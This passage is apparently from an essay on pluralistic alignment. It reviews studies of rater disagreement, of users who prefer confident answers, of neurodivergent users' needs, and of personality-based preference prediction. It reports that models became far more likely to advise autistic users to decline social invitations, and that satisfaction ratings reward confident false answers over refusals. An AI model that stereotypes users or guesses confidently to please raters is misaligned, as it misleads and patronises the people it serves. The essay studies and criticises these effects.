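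How the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model, in the same units.

| Method of handling disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Use only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

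Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority votes suppress. But averaging also erases individual opinions, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. These two methods, which performed best, both use the strength of everyone's ratings and reduce the effect of any one person's mistakes. The five-point scale also helped, since reducing the ratings to a yes or no cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. The poor result for unanimous ratings may just reflect a lack of data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies.

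GPT-4o mini scored the trained models, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. "Less toxic" therefore means less toxic by one AI model's standard, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. Raters within each group also often disagreed about toxicity, with agreement ranging from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. And we can't tell from the ratings whether women objected more strongly to the same remarks or noticed remarks that men missed. A developer should represent differences in how strongly raters object, but could resolve differences in what they notice by pointing the remarks out.

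### Users who want a definite answer

Pluralistic alignment is harder when people give high ratings to something that serves them badly. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people with a high need for closure preferred a system that never refused to answer, and they were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. A developer could give these users what they rate highly, or give them clear answers that are accurate and state any uncertainty.

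Satisfaction ratings favour a system that never refuses. In the estimates, people with a high need for closure rate a false answer about 1.6 points above a refusal on a five-point scale, and a true answer only 0.67 points above a false one. Training on such ratings would reward guessing much more than being right. The incentive is similar for people with a low need for closure, who rate a false answer about 1.5 points above a refusal and a true answer 0.84 points above a false one.

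Nahar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply wrongly names the town of State College, and the other says the system isn't confident enough to answer. A user might suspect the first reply is wrong and still prefer it.

In a third reply, the system could say that Harrisburg is the capital today and probably was in 1850, that it hasn't confirmed the date, and that the state archives could settle it. This reply starts with a definite statement, labels the guess as a guess, and gives the user a way to check it. It respects a wish for definite answers without lowering the standard of evidence. Both matter because the wish may be a value, while mistaking false answers for true ones is an error the user would want to avoid.

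Nahar and colleagues similarly advise developers not to lower their standards for people who want certainty, but to give them fuller explanations and clearer next steps. Their evidence that this would work is thin. Across all types of response, people with a high need for closure were 0.28 points more satisfied with systems that gave reasons for refusing, compared with 0.05 for those with a low need. But the reasons did not clearly improve satisfaction with the refusals themselves more for people with a high need, so the larger benefit may be due to chance. Participants also never saw a labelled guess.

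Users might rate labelled guesses lower than confident ones. In the experiment, people were more satisfied with responses when they thought the AI was more confident. Nahar and colleagues also cite a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's answers. Relying less is good when the answer is a guess, so a developer should measure what users come to believe as well as how satisfied they are.

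None of this requires knowing who has a high need for closure, because people at every level of that need preferred false answers to refusals. The developer could give everyone the clearer reply.

### What neurodivergent users ask for

Some users need different things from a chatbot. Neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), think or process information differently from the typical, or "neurotypical", pattern. In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025) searched 61 neurodivergent communities on Reddit for discussions of AI. Only autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia had enough posts to study, so the researchers read 1,653 posts and comments from the 27 communities for those conditions.

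One person with ADHD complained that ChatGPT's answers were "very neurotypical" and took many rounds of prompting to match their thinking. A person with dyslexia pointed out that they still had to read whatever it wrote. An autistic user liked the idea of an AI life coach, but their mind went blank when anyone asked them questions, so they rewrote a popular prompt that had told the chatbot to keep asking them.

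Most of these requests, such as those for spoken answers and fewer questions, concern presentation and leave the content of the advice unchanged. The complaint about neurotypical answers concerns the content itself, because a plan for the day that suits most people may be useless to someone who can't easily switch between tasks. That person needs a different plan, even though the usual one isn't wrong for the people it suits.

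Pooled feedback could easily hide the needs of a minority of raters. If 20% of raters always preferred a numbered list and the rest always preferred a paragraph, training would push the model towards paragraphs for everyone, unless the model could learn to ask users what they prefer or adapt to them.

Carik and colleagues don't trace the complaints to preference training. Many neurotypical users also need several attempts to get a useful answer. The posts were anonymous and date from November 2022 to January 2024. Spoken conversation with chatbots has since become common, which should help some people with dyslexia.

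### Advice after a user mentions autism

Users might expect better answers if they tell a chatbot about a condition. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users say they are autistic. They wrote scenarios based on 12 stereotypes about autistic people and had AI models produce variations. Each scenario ended in a choice, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Six models gave 345,000 replies to prompts with and without a statement that the user was autistic.

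On average, mentioning autism made the models about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave that advice 74% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 16% of the time otherwise. Most of the models were also more likely to advise autistic users to stick with familiar choices, avoid confrontation and stay home instead of going on a date.

This steering goes wrong because the models changed their advice as though information about how a person's mind works were information about what the person wanted. Stereotypes explain only part of the change. When the researchers had users describe themselves directly, for example as introverted, the models' advice often shifted differently than it did after a mention of autism.

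The researchers then showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was angry that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and said of its advice to autistic people, "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody." Another appreciated the caution, because they didn't want a chatbot to push them towards burnout. Several participants liked that replies to autistic users were more direct and specific. Only one said they wouldn't mention autism when asking for advice.

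The models are older than those in use in late 2026, and the experiment forced them to choose between two options, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary conversations today. The audit also doesn't show which advice was right. The interviews suggest that no single answer could be right for all autistic users, and that a model should ask each user what they find tiring or what they hope to get from the evening.

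### Predicting preferences from personality

A system might instead work out a user's traits from earlier conversations. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PACIFIC* with the Big Five personality traits. For their main dataset, they generated 1,200 synthetic preferences with matching multiple-choice questions, each designed around a high or low level of one trait. They also used PrefEval, an existing set of 1,000 synthetic preferences. Fifteen people checked samples of the new data and chose the intended answer 78% of the time.

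The task was to predict a preference that the user had never stated. With no information about the user, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, chose the right answer from four options 26% of the time. Giving it five of the user's preferences that reflected a mixture of traits raised this to 29%, and giving it five that reflected the same trait as the question raised it to 63%. Labelling those five with the trait raised it to 76%.

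Real conversations have no trait labels. When the system had to search an unlabelled history for relevant preferences, its accuracy was 30% with an ordinary search method and 43% after the researchers trained the search to find preferences that reflected the same trait.

These results show that a model can use links between personality and preference that researchers have built into the data, but not how strong those links are in people. For example, Zhao and colleagues assume that an anxious traveller will prefer a three-hour layover to a 45-minute one. Many would, but some anxious people hate waiting in airports. This assumption resembles the inference from autism to staying at home, except that here the researchers made it when they designed the data.

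The model also had trouble recognising low levels of a trait. From users' stated preferences, it identified every high level but no more than 40% of the low ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that RLHF taught it to avoid descriptions that sound unflattering, such as low conscientiousness. If so, preference training could make a model worse at adapting to the people it already serves least well.

Among the real raters in PluriHarms, a much wider set of traits explained little of the variation in judgments of harm. The work on value profiles found that past ratings predicted a rater's judgments better. A developer who already has a user's choices may therefore gain little by turning them into a personality score.

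### Objections to sorting people by how they think

Inferring users' traits can lead to stereotyping and invades their privacy. A system's guess that a user is autistic may be wrong, and even a correct guess is weak evidence of what that person wants. The guess also creates a sensitive record that the user never agreed to. Carik and colleagues warn that training on neurodivergent people's data carries similar risks, because many neurodivergent people fear stigma.

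Asking about needs avoids much of this. A user can request spoken answers or numbered steps without naming a condition. Wohn and colleagues propose that sharing such information should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and easy. The last two conflict, since detailed settings take effort and automatic learning from past chats gives the user less control. A request for spoken answers may still hint at dyslexia, but a developer who offers everyone the same settings and doesn't store guesses about why someone chose them has much less information to misuse.

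Another objection is that calling a view "cognitive" can be a way to dismiss it. A developer who dislikes a minority's votes could say those raters misunderstood the question. Neurodivergent people have reason to worry about this. Carik and colleagues describe research on Twitter in which autistic people saw autism as a natural form of human diversity, while researchers often treated it as a medical problem.

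The word "cognitive" should therefore describe a disagreement between two people, never a defect in one of them. Under the working test, a difference counts as cognitive only if someone changes their mind, and that person may belong to the majority. In the example with the factual error, the 60 raters who missed it need correcting. If neither person changes their mind, the developer has no grounds for discounting either view.

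The most serious objection is that cognition and values may not be separable at all. Suppose noise exhausts an autistic user, who therefore prefers a quiet evening to drinks with colleagues. The exhaustion comes from how the user perceives the world, and the preference is a sensible response to it. A colleague who fully understood this might agree that the user should stay at home but still choose to go out. Neither has made a mistake, and they choose differently because of a lasting difference in perception. Similarly, in the studies of moral dilemmas, reasoning style partly predicted judgments that contained no factual error.

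A developer can often act without knowing whether raters disagree because of how they think or what they value. If the disagreement depends on a checkable fact, the model should give everyone that fact. If the best choice depends on the person, the model should ask about that person's needs. When neither applies and nobody can tell where the disagreement comes from, it is safer to present it as a difference in views. Some mistakes will then survive as opinions, but other users will be able to see and challenge them.
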